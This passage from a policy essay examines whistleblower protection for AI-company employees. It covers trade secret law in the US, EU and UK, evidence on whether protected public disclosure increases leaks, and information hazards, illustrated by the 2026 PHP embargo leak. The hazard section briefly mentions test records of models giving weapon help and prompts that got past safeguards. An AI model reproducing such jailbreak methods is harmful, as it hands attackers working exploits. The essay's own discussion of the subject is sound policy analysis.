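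How much AI companies would give up by adopting the fourth principle depends on how much risk information is a trade secret and how much of it the law already lets employees reveal.

### What makes something a trade secret

European and American law use nearly the same test. Information is a trade secret if:

- people who work in the field do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out
- it has commercial value because it is secret
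- its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret

*Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) traces the EU's definition of a trade secret to TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Britain copied the definition into regulations in 2018 and kept it after leaving the EU. A company doesn't have to register a trade secret, and the company's rights last as long as the information stays secret.

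A company can share a trade secret with staff and contractors who have agreed to keep it confidential without losing its protection. A combination of well-known parts can also be a trade secret, as Dubey explains. An AI company might train its models using ten published techniques and still have a trade secret in how it combines them. The general skills a researcher picks up in the normal course of her work aren't trade secrets, and she can take them to her next job.

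A company that restricts access to its code and makes staff sign confidentiality agreements is surely taking reasonable steps to protect its secrets, even if it has promised not to retaliate against someone who publishes them as a last resort. If it sued a rival for stealing its training method, the rival might argue that a company that lets its own staff publish its secrets isn't really trying to keep them. This further objection to the fourth principle looks weak, because the law doesn't require every possible step.

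Most warnings are not trade secrets because they lack the required commercial value. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, refers to other people who could "obtain economic value" from disclosing or using the information. A rival could use a training method, but it is harder to see how it would use the news that somebody had skipped a test.

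### Sorting what an AI employee might know

| Information | Is it a trade secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) | Yes, unless the company has released them | Anyone with a copy can run the model |
| A training method | Usually | A rival could use it to improve its own models |
| Evaluation scores | Sometimes | Detailed scores can show which techniques work, but a single bad result rarely helps a rival |
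| An unpublished incident | Rarely | The event itself has little commercial use, though a technical account of its cause might |
| An executive's decision to skip a test | Almost never | Rivals already know how to skip a test |

Evaluation scores are the hardest to classify as secret or not. Companies publish many of their scores as advertising, so they can't easily claim that scores in general are secret. But a table comparing twenty versions of a model could save a competitor months of work by showing which changes helped. An employee who wants to show that a model is dangerous will usually need to reveal only one row of that table.

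A company's lawyer could argue that the last two rows of the table belong higher up, citing the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive. Under its recitals, information has commercial value if, for example, its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, and news of a skipped test would certainly do that. The lawyer's reading is probably wrong. If such harm were enough, anything sufficiently embarrassing would be a trade secret, but the recitals also require a "legitimate interest" in keeping the information confidential, and a company has a poor claim to one when it wants to hide its own misconduct. An employee who relied on this would still be risking her savings.

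Information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret is still confidential if the employee's contract covers it. The classification matters because trade secret law gives the company more legal options against her, and in the United States she could also face criminal prosecution. It also shows that the objection to the fourth principle concerns a fairly small part of what employees might want to reveal, mostly weights and methods.

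### The US rule

American law lets an employee reveal a trade secret to officials and lawyers, but not to the public. The rule is in section 1833(b), which the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter. A person is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees.

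The law firm Troutman says the immunity is meant to prevent employers from using the threat of a trade secret lawsuit to "bully whistleblowers". The previous exception covered only reports to an agency with authority over the violation, but Congress now lets an employee take her suspicion to any official. That helps in a field where it is often unclear which agency is responsible. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or in a policy those agreements refer to. An employer that fails to do so can still sue the employee under the federal act, but can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees from her.

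The immunity covers reports of suspected violations of law, but not reports of lawful dangers, which some other rules protect. Suppose a safety researcher in California tells the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and attaches a secret test method to prove it. SB 53 may protect her job, but section 1833(b) does not protect her from a trade secret claim over the attachment, though a judge might well refuse to enforce such a claim. She would be safer if she could honestly say that she also suspected a violation, such as a misleading safety statement.

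The immunity does not cover publication, even if the danger is serious and officials have neglected it. Lacking immunity does not by itself make prison likely for an employee who publishes a secret. Theft of trade secrets carries a maximum sentence of ten years, but under section 1832 a prosecutor must prove that she meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and that she intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* summarises the offence as theft "for pecuniary gain". Someone who published a test method to warn people could plausibly argue that she wanted nobody to profit from it.

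A lawsuit is the more realistic threat, because the company can sue over a breach of secrecy without proving any such motive. It could ask for damages and a court order against further disclosure.

### The two EU directives

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also normally makes disclosing a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement unlawful. But Article 5(b) requires courts to dismiss the company's claim if the employee disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Member states may protect trade secrets more strongly than the directive requires, but they can't remove this exception.

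"Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" must cover more than illegal activity, or legislators would not have needed the extra words. An executive who orders staff to leave a dangerous result out of a safety report may be guilty of misconduct even if no rule required the company to publish it. The exception is less useful where nobody has behaved badly, such as when a company has followed good practice and its model is dangerous anyway. An employee could then try to rely on Article 5(a), which protects freedom of expression, or Article 5(d), which protects other legitimate interests.

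Article 5(b) doesn't require an employee to report to anyone before she goes public, so in that respect it is more generous than the fourth principle. In BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016), German industry and employers' federations objected that the draft article protected informants too strongly, but legislators kept it. However, a court might reject the defence if she acted mainly for revenge.

The larger weakness of Article 5(b) is that it protects her only against trade secret claims. The company can't obtain damages or an injunction under the directive, but the article doesn't stop it from dismissing her.

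Under Article 21(7) of the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, an employee who meets the directive's conditions for going public incurs no liability for disclosing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The disclosure then also counts as lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive. According to the Whistleblower Directive's recitals, a company that sues her must prove that she did not meet the conditions.

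The recitals call the two directives "complementary" and say that the 2016 exceptions still apply to disclosures outside the scope of the 2019 directive. An employee who reveals a secret to expose lawful misconduct can therefore rely on Article 5(b) immediately, though she may lose her job. Oddly, if the conduct is worse and breaches the AI Act, she seems to have to rely on the 2019 directive, which usually means reporting to an authority and waiting for months.

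She could try to avoid the wait by relying on Article 5(b) anyway. The company would answer that a disclosure about a breach falls under the 2019 directive, so she had to follow its rules. She would reply that Article 5(b) expressly covers "illegal activity", and that member states may not use the 2019 directive to reduce protection people already had. Her argument seems slightly better, because a directive meant to help whistleblowers should not leave them worse off in a trade secret case, but the point is not clearly settled. The Trade Secrets Directive required the European Commission to evaluate it by 9 June 2026, which was an obvious opportunity to clear this up.

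### Lion Laboratories and the UK defence

Britain's 2018 regulations did not reproduce the Article 5 exceptions. An employee there relies partly on the whistleblowing rules in the Employment Rights Act, which have no separate test for trade secrets. Judges have also developed a defence to claims for breach of confidence, under which a court can decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the company's right to secrecy.

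The leading case on revealing a danger that involves no lawbreaking is *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*. The Court of Appeal heard it in March 1984, and it was reported in 1985. Lion made the Intoximeter, which police used to measure drivers' alcohol levels. Two former employees took four internal documents to the press. The documents indicated faults in the machine that might have led courts to convict a significant number of innocent motorists. Lion sued the two men and Express Newspapers, and a judge granted a temporary injunction against publication.

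The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction, even though everyone accepted that the documents were confidential and that the men had no right to take them. Nobody accused Lion of serious misconduct, and Lion argued that the defence required it. Lord Justice Griffiths saw "no sensible reason" for such a limit. He held that it could be vital for the public to learn part of a company's confidential information even if the company had done nothing wrong. Lord Justice Stephenson added that the informer's motive was irrelevant. The important point was that people's liberty might depend on whether the machine worked.

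This case is unusually close to that of an AI company's employee who knows of a danger that breaks no law. In both, a company sells a product that affects people who never chose to use it, its own staff doubt that the product is reliable, and the doubts stay in internal memos. The English defence suits such a case better than Article 5(b) because the employee need not accuse anyone of misconduct.

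Lion's case has limits as a guide for AI employees. Stephenson warned that the public interest is sometimes best served by telling the police or another responsible body, not the press. That objection was weaker in Lion's case because the police were using the machine. An AI employee who could turn to a competent regulator would find it harder to justify going to a newspaper. The documents in Lion's case also described how well the machine worked, and a competitor could not have used them to build one. The court was deciding only whether the newspaper could publish before a full trial, not whether an employer could dismiss someone for a similar leak.

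Since 2000, section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 has made such injunctions harder to obtain. A company must normally show that it is likely to win at trial, and the court must pay particular regard to freedom of expression. Companies still succeed, as in the 2017 case *BHAM v Reuters Ltd*, where the High Court stopped the news agency from publishing information from a hedge fund's confidential papers for investors. An employee with evidence of a threat to people's safety would have a much stronger argument than Reuters had, but *Lion Laboratories* doesn't guarantee that she would win.

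### Does a warning need the secret?

Supporters of whistleblower protection often answer the trade secret objection by saying that an employee can warn people without revealing any secrets. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, suggest that the fear of lost secrets may be "overblown". They argue that a company's process for testing safety might be a trade secret, but the finding that a model poses a substantial risk may well not be. They add that there are few examples of whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees may have kept quiet partly because the law punishes such disclosures, and they might behave differently under a more permissive rule.

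The distinction between finding and method works well in practice. William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen its most advanced models, and he did not need to explain how. In *London Regional Transport v Mayor of London* (2001), the Court of Appeal refused to block publication of a consultants' report that criticised the government's plans for funding the London Underground, in a version that left out the commercially sensitive material. An AI employee could often do the same by giving a reporter the page that records a failed test, but not the pages that describe how the testers ran it.

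The reply is weaker when the company denies everything. Microsoft at first denied Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about its Bing test in India. After the New York Times published the claim, Microsoft confirmed that the test had used an early version of GPT-4, which the safety board it ran with OpenAI had not reviewed beforehand. A document might have settled the matter sooner. But a document that records only a conclusion may not be enough, because the meaning of a test result depends on how the testers obtained it. Suppose an employee reveals that a model gave working instructions for a weapon. Experts will want to know whether it did so in three attempts out of ten or three out of ten thousand, whether the testers had switched off its safeguards, and whether a search engine would have given the same help. Some of the answers may be trade secrets, and if the employee withholds them, the company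 can call the result meaningless, perhaps correctly.

Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related problem in American criminal trials, where courts have often refused to let defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. A defendant who suspects a fault can't prove it without the code. Katyal argues that whistleblowers can help correct this imbalance in access to information because they have seen material that outsiders can't.

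Wilson and colleagues would let employees show trade secrets to the authorities but would still prohibit publishing them. This works if the authority has the expertise to judge the evidence and is willing to announce what it finds. If it lacks both, the public can only weigh the employee's word against the company's.

An independent expert could examine the secret and tell the public only whether the warning was sound, but the law makes this difficult. Section 1833(b) does not protect disclosure to an outside expert who is neither an official nor a lawyer, even if the expert promises confidentiality, and EU law treats disclosure to a civil society organisation as public. Trade secret law concerns disclosure without the holder's consent, so if a company adopted the letter's second principle and authorised reports to an independent organisation, its staff could lawfully show that organisation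 the secrets.

A company that allowed independent checks would have a fair case for a narrower version of the fourth principle, one that excluded only model weights and detailed methods. Employees would lose very little, because hardly any warning requires the public to see a model's weights, and experts could check the methods in private. Without such checks, the case for the exclusion would be much weaker, because secrecy would also keep outsiders from testing the company's denials.

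### The Eve case

Trade secret law should not stop Eve from publishing (a), the bare finding, in any of the three systems, because a rival can do little with it. In the United States, however, her contract can forbid it and her company can dismiss her. If the scores in (b) are a trade secret, publishing them in the United States exposes her to a lawsuit. In the EU, she can publish them if she needs them to reveal a breach and has met the Whistleblower Directive's conditions for going public. If the omission was lawful but amounted to misconduct, Article 5(b) would defeat a trade secret claim over the scores as early as day 30, though it would not protect her from dismissal. In the UK, she could probably publish the scores, relying on *Lion Laboratories*. None of the three systems is likely to let her publish (c), the test method. American law gives her no immunity for it, EU law is unlikely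 to protect her because she does not need it to reveal the omission, and a British court would expect her to take it to a responsible body instead.

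## Does a protected public option lead to more leaks?

Even if the fourth principle excluded model weights and training methods, a company could still have a reason to refuse it. If employees know they can talk to a reporter without losing their jobs, more of them may do so, and their colleagues may stop sharing information with them. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who called the request "underdefined", raised this objection in June 2024.

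### What the critics fear

Achiam's posts, which Mowshowitz reproduces, describe a "delicate and important trust equilibrium" at the leading AI companies. Staff could freely voice worries about AI in public, with the support of company leaders, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. Achiam thought the letter put this arrangement at risk. He expected colleagues to exclude anyone who might later take a product launch to the press: "Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings". He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection has to exist, but would have asked only for the freedom to discuss risks without revealing anything confidential.

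If Achiam is right, the principle would defeat its own purpose, because safety staff can't warn anyone about a problem they never hear of.

The principle also leaves each employee to judge whether a process has failed, so the risk of a mistaken judgment grows as more people know about a problem. Suppose 200 people have seen a worrying test result, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the company is ignoring it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The real figure would probably be lower because colleagues talk to each other, but the decision to publish would still tend to fall to the most alarmed person in the group, who may well be mistaken.

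A second opinion could stop an employee from going public over a misunderstanding. Ganz and Koch mention Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. But experts can't say much about how alarming a confidential test result is without seeing it.

### How supporters answer

Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic and did not sign the letter, replied to Achiam that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns. They knew she might delay or stop the launch, but they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply answers only part of the objection, because she was describing objections she made inside the company. A product team might welcome those and still be wary of someone who could take its documents to a newspaper.

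Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's staff had ever been as free to speak as Achiam described, since current employees did not talk in public as though confidentiality were the only limit. Beth Barnes, the former OpenAI researcher who runs METR, wrote that she and many others had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. She also wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, so that companies would trust her with confidential information. A promise not to retaliate would not remove that motive, because a researcher who leaked carelessly would still struggle to find collaborators or another job.

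Companies can also damage trust themselves. After OpenAI's exit agreements became public, an employee who had just resigned wrote on the company's internal messaging system that "my trust in them has been completely broken". The message became public because CNBC saw it. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers over another alleged leak. AI companies therefore already have leaks, even without a pledge to protect the people responsible.

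A pledge might add to those leaks or replace some of them. Someone who leaks anonymously has no reason to try other processes first or to hold anything back, whereas the fourth principle protects only people who do both (or who have no adequate process to try). Some leakers would probably accept these conditions in return for protection, but others would see little reason to if they were confident they wouldn't be caught.

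The signatories mainly argue from incentives. A manager has a reason to read a report if ignoring it could put it in a newspaper. This threat works best if nobody has to carry it out, and Saunders thought that fair processes would make the public option unnecessary. Hilton reasoned similarly that a company loses little by quietly breaking voluntary safety commitments unless its staff can speak out.

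Mowshowitz prefers a third arrangement, in which companies keep the prohibition and people break it only when the danger is serious enough to justify accepting the punishment. He calls this "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn". Serious personal consequences would certainly deter trivial leaks, but they would deter some people much more than others, however great the danger. Ganz and Koch point out that many AI workers in the United States are not citizens and could lose their visas along with their jobs.

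If the critics are right, we should expect a noticeable number of employees to use a protected public option to go to the press, some before trying anything else, and colleagues to become more guarded. If the signatories are right, we should expect most people to still start inside the company, the few who go to the press to have usually tried elsewhere first, and employers to improve their internal channels.

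### Where people take their concerns

Britain is a good place to test the predictions because its law has protected some disclosures to the press, including those by employees of private companies, since 1999. For *Whistleblowing: the inside story* (2013), the charity Public Concern at Work (now Protect) and the University of Greenwich studied 1,000 calls to the charity's advice line. The researchers coded advisers' notes on each case, working back from December 2010 to August 2009. A member of the charity's staff did most of the coding, after practising with a Greenwich researcher until their results matched.

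In 132 cases the caller had not yet raised the concern with anyone. The other 868 had raised it at least once:

| Attempt | People | Inside the organisation | Outside it | To the media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 91% | 7% | 4 people |
| Second | 483 | 73% | 23% | 2 people |
| Third | 141 | 60% | 36% | 2 people |
| Fourth | 22 | 48% | 48% | 2 people |

Just over half of the first reports went to a line manager, and the remainder went to a trade union. Callers had raised concerns 1,514 times in total, and only ten of those attempts (0.7%) were to the media. Even if ten different people made them, those people were little more than 1% of the callers who had spoken up.

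This doesn't fit well with the idea that a protected public option sends large numbers of people to the press. It fits the signatories' prediction better, though not perfectly. People did look further afield as their earlier attempts failed, but four of the ten approaches to the media were first attempts. The study also found that professionals, managers and executives were more likely than other workers to go to the media early. AI researchers have more in common with those groups than with the care assistants and shop workers who also called the line.

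Achiam's objection treats disclosure as a single decision that an employee makes when she feels morally obliged. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, used the same 868 cases to study it as a series of steps. 44% of callers had raised their concern once before contacting the charity, and another 39% had raised it twice. Some probably tried again after getting advice, but the charity seldom heard back from them.

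Many people who don't report wrongdoing internally stay silent. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, cites a 2017 survey in its *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026). Of the Europeans who had experienced or witnessed corruption, 81% had not reported it, mainly because they feared retaliation.

### How often internal channels fail

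The signatories were right that internal channels often fail. In the Greenwich study, the most common result of raising a concern was that nobody did anything about it. Persistence helped, but it was also risky. The share of concerns that led to an investigation rose from 20% at the first attempt to 52% at the third. Among the 297 people who described how management reacted to their first report, 24% lost their jobs, 33% suffered some other formal penalty, such as demotion or suspension, and only 7% received support. At the third attempt, about a third of those who described a reaction had been dismissed.

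The charity's recent figures are no better. Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) records 3,589 new cases in 2025. Of the whistleblowers the charity advised, 38% said their employer had ignored their concerns, and 71% said they had been victimised, suspended, dismissed or forced to resign.

One of them, whom Protect calls Georgia, worked for a luxury retailer and saw her manager overcharge a customer and keep the difference. She reported it through the company's whistleblowing channel and asked for her name to be kept confidential. The company called her to a meeting with human resources and the manager, where she had to repeat her accusation, and dismissed her the next day. She later won a five-figure settlement. Even when a company has a whistleblowing channel, handling reports this way can discourage other employees from speaking up.

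The Greenwich figures also support Achiam's worry that people who speak up can lose their colleagues' trust. About one caller in five described how co-workers had reacted to the first report. Of these 178 reactions, 174 involved bullying, ostracism or a formal complaint against the caller, and four were supportive. But more than nine in ten of these first reports had stayed inside the organisation, so the hostility can't have been mainly a response to leaks, and withholding protection for public disclosure would not have spared most of these callers.

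### Do employers improve their channels?

The evidence for the signatories' incentive argument is weaker. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a review the accountancy firm did for the government, reports that more employers have set up internal procedures, even though no general law requires them to. Some of the literature it surveyed suggests that a procedure gives an employer some protection against external reports, as the signatories would expect. But Grant Thornton attributes the growth mainly to industry regulators and to employers' own wish to find problems early. Some of its sources say that whistleblowing law does not necessarily motivate employers with good procedures.

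The charity Protect evidently doesn't think the threat of public disclosure has been enough to make British employers take reports seriously. In 2025 it campaigned for a stronger legal duty on employers to investigate concerns. The House of Lords voted for one, but the Commons overturned it. The threat may be too weak in Britain because so few people carry it out, or because employers know that a worker who goes to the press faces years of litigation with no certainty of winning. An AI company's pledge might work better if employees trusted it, but relying on the pledge alone would be unwise when the company could also promise to answer each report by a fixed date.

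### What the official reviews count

Grant Thornton's review covered 67 publications, 35 interviews and six focus groups, and drew no overall conclusion about whether the British framework works. The firm warned that its evidence leaned towards bad experiences, because people whose employers dealt with a concern properly are hard to find. In November 2025 a business minister accepted that the framework may not be working as well as intended (Dearden, 2025, *Disclosure of Information*).

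The review's statistics come from employment tribunals and from the regulators and other bodies on the government's list of prescribed persons. The listed bodies recorded 193,260 disclosures in the five years to March 2022. The number rose over the period, but these figures don't cover disclosures to the press. They are also an unreliable count of reports to regulators. The Pensions Regulator's figure fell by 99.9% when it changed its policy the following year.

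Tribunal judgments might show how many claimants had gone to a newspaper, and whether they had tried anything else first. Grant Thornton tried to extract information from the judgments with an AI model, but the results were too inaccurate to use. The firm gathered its evidence in late 2023, and a current model could probably extract the information accurately enough.

The EU's figures have a similar gap. Under Article 27 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, member states are asked for yearly statistics on reports to the authorities, if they have them, but not on public disclosures. The European Commission's July 2024 report assessed how well governments had written the Directive into national law. It found that every country had adopted the main provisions but that many had done so badly, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*.

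A fuller evaluation followed, with a public questionnaire held between January and April 2026, according to Nowers and Terracol (2026) in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*. The EESC contributed evidence from 84 organisations in Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania. Only 40 of them, including four business groups, completed the EESC's own questionnaire, so that questionnaire is a better guide to informed opinion than to how often anything happens. In *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, the EESC calls for governments to collect and publish data on whistleblowing procedures and their outcomes, and argues that whistleblowing systems work better when journalists can safely report on matters of public interest.

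None of these official statistics would show an increase in unjustified public disclosures if there had been one. The argument that a protected public option does not lead to many more leaks therefore depends heavily on the advice-line study.

### From British workplaces to AI companies

The true share of people who go to the press is probably higher than the study's 1%, because someone who leaks anonymously, or who goes straight to a journalist and is never caught, has little need of an employment advice line. The study also exaggerates how often internal channels fail, since people whose managers fix the problem seldom call either.

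The British figures also have no comparison group. The same law covered nearly every caller, so nobody can tell how many would have gone to the press without it. British law also sets strict conditions for public disclosure, and Grant Thornton found that many workers don't know what protection they have. A company that announced the fourth principle to all its staff would offer something simpler and better known. The figures are an especially poor guide to a company with no adequate process, whose staff could go to the press immediately.

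Only 12 of the 1,000 callers worked in science or technology, while 29% worked in health or social care. Many callers had nothing that a national newspaper would print. An AI researcher with evidence of a dangerous model would have reporters competing for her story, and might believe that millions of lives were at stake. Both would make going to the press more tempting than it was for someone like Georgia.

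AI staff may also say too little. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses outside experts whom a company invites to check whether it follows its own safety rules. Drawing on research in other industries, the paper warns that employees may hold back even from these reviewers. Staff may fear retaliation or doubt that anything will change, and those with shares may not want to delay a profitable launch. But employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. This lends some support to the independent organisation in the letter's second principle, which could hear about those problems without anyone going to the press.

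The number of leaks may matter less to an AI company than what is in them. If 100 of its employees raised concerns and the British pattern held, about one would approach a journalist. A care home could survive one bad story, but an AI company could lose a valuable secret through one careless disclosure. The low British figure is therefore a reason to worry more about what a pledge would let each person publish than about how many people it would protect.

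Achiam's prediction that product teams would shut out safety staff remains largely untested, because the British data cover how colleagues treated people who had already spoken up and don't measure how much colleagues told people who might. A company could test the prediction by adopting the principle for a year and surveying its safety researchers before and after. The survey could ask how often colleagues invited them to launch meetings and whether they saw problems in time to object.

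## When the information itself is dangerous to publish

An employee who publishes her company's training method costs the company money, but if she publishes a working method of attack, people who have nothing to do with the company may get hurt, and nobody can undo the release. Even a company with no commercial secrets could refuse the fourth principle for this reason.

The problem is common in AI safety because the best evidence of a danger is often an example of it. A tester who can prove that a model gives good advice on building a weapon probably has that advice in her files.

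### What an attacker learns

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The harm can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be enough if a skilled person can work out the rest. Even drawing attention to facts that are already public can help an attacker, who has countless options and does not know which are worth pursuing.

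Information of this kind is hazardous information. An AI company's employee may know several things about the same danger, some much more hazardous than others:

| Information | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the danger exists | A model can help with a serious cyberattack | A reason to try it |
| How large it is | The model succeeded in three attempts out of ten | A better idea of whether trying is worthwhile |
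| How to exploit it | The prompts that got past the safeguards | Most of the work already done |

The public mainly needs to know that the danger exists, and then how large it is. Hardly anyone needs to know how to exploit the underlying fault, except the people who have to verify or fix it.

Revealing that a danger exists still carries some risk. Bostrom points out that merely showing something like a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to build one. The effect is probably small for most AI dangers, since companies already publish reports on whether their models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. It is larger when a model is already on sale and has a weakness that nobody outside the company knew about, because anyone with an account could start looking for it the same day.

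Secrecy also has drawbacks. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, as when the British government tried to ban the rather dull memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s and made it a bestseller. He also thinks outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. An AI company could claim that an embarrassing test result is too dangerous to publish, and people might believe that more readily than a claim that the result is a trade secret.

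### The unilateralist's curse

When many people hold the same hazardous information, any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Even if he cares about the public as much as his colleagues do, the information gets out because the person with the most favourable view of publishing it decides for the whole group.

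Suppose publication would do more harm than good, and each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 1%, this is again about 87% for 200 employees, but only about 10% for ten.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a simple model. Each person's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error, and she publishes if her estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly publishing. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. With 200 people, somebody would almost certainly publish. A 1% chance of error per person corresponds to a true value of about −2.3, so the 87% figure describes a release that nearly everyone can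 see is a bad idea.

The model assumes that people judge independently. If the 200 employees worked in 20 teams and each team always reached a single view, the figure would fall from 87% to 18%. The model also assumes that everyone who thinks publication is justified goes ahead. In practice, many would keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. The fourth principle would reduce that fear, and so remove some of the protection it gives against mistaken publication.

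But the same arithmetic can help the public. If a company is hiding something that people ought to know, and each of 200 employees has only a 1% chance of being willing to reveal it, there is again an 87% chance that someone will. Bostrom and colleagues consider this objection using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most of his peers with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so he would have kept quiet if he had deferred to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may be more likely to remember leaks that turned out well, and that an imaginary vote could include outsiders as well as those with access. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in response, cites the historical record as a reason to doubt that unilateral action usually does harm.

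Ellsberg published a history of government decisions. In the late 1970s, by contrast, staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the Cold War. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism at the time. Bostrom and colleagues do not say whether publication was a mistake, but readers could have debated nuclear policy without knowing how the bomb worked. The historical case for leaks is much stronger for findings than for methods. A company can also limit the harm from a mistaken finding by rebutting it, which it cannot do for a correct method.

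### Catching mistakes before publication

People can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse. An employee should ask whether publishing would still be right if everyone else who had seen the same evidence had decided against it, which requires no calculation. In one version of the model, when two people could publish, each should do so only if they estimate the benefit at above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, stresses that the curse depends on people failing to make this allowance, so it is not a flaw in all group action.

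Talking to someone else, or having to report the problem first, can also catch mistakes. The effect depends on how many it catches:

| Share of mistakes caught before publication | Chance that at least one of 200 people wrongly publishes |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Half | 63% |
| Nine in ten | 18% |
| 99 in 100 | 2% |

The person who receives an employee's required report may know that engineers have already fixed the fault, or that dozens of other people saw the same result and found an innocent explanation. This can correct the employee's mistake only if the recipient tells her. If the company never replies, she goes public after 30 days knowing no more than she did on the first day. A company that worries about hazardous leaks therefore has a strong reason to answer its staff properly.

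Bostrom and colleagues point out that consultation may itself be dangerous, because it involves sharing the information. An employee with a working attack method should show it to one qualified person, not to all 200 colleagues.

### How security researchers publish flaws

Computer security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's developers privately, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) states the basic rule that details stay private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves.

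Many researchers also set a deadline, since developers might otherwise never fix the flaw. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, normally allows 90 days. If the developers fix the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. If they miss the deadline, it publishes the details anyway. In 2025 the team began a trial in which it publicly announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

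The fourth principle follows a similar order, with a private report, a chance to respond and then publication. But a software flaw usually has a fix, and the details do little harm once people have installed it. A dangerous ability in an AI model may have no fix, and if the company has let people download the model, it can't recall the copies, so the details could stay dangerous for years. For AI, a missed deadline is therefore a good reason to publish the finding without the method.

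### The PHP leak

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 a developer working for the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, noticed the first signs of a serious flaw, though nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

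On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. The fix was now urgent. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a plan to get fixes to the biggest web hosts before releasing them to everyone in October. Everyone involved was supposed to keep quiet until then. They were worried about how quickly current AI models can turn a newly disclosed flaw into an attack, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026).

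On 20 October the catalogue numbers of this flaw and a related one began circulating online. One person who posted them, a user of the forum Hacker News, had heard about the flaws from a contact and wanted others to know that the coming update was urgent. The user had not known about the embargo and later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The foundation says the leak came two days before its target date, but Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, says it was one day. It released the fixes on 21 October, earlier than planned. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

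The foundation also accused Chainguard, a software security company, of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard had shipped fixes early, and attackers can often find a flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks had justified releasing them early. Barnes thinks those reports don't hold up and that Lorenc made the wrong call (2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). But someone did have an attack by then. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the release.

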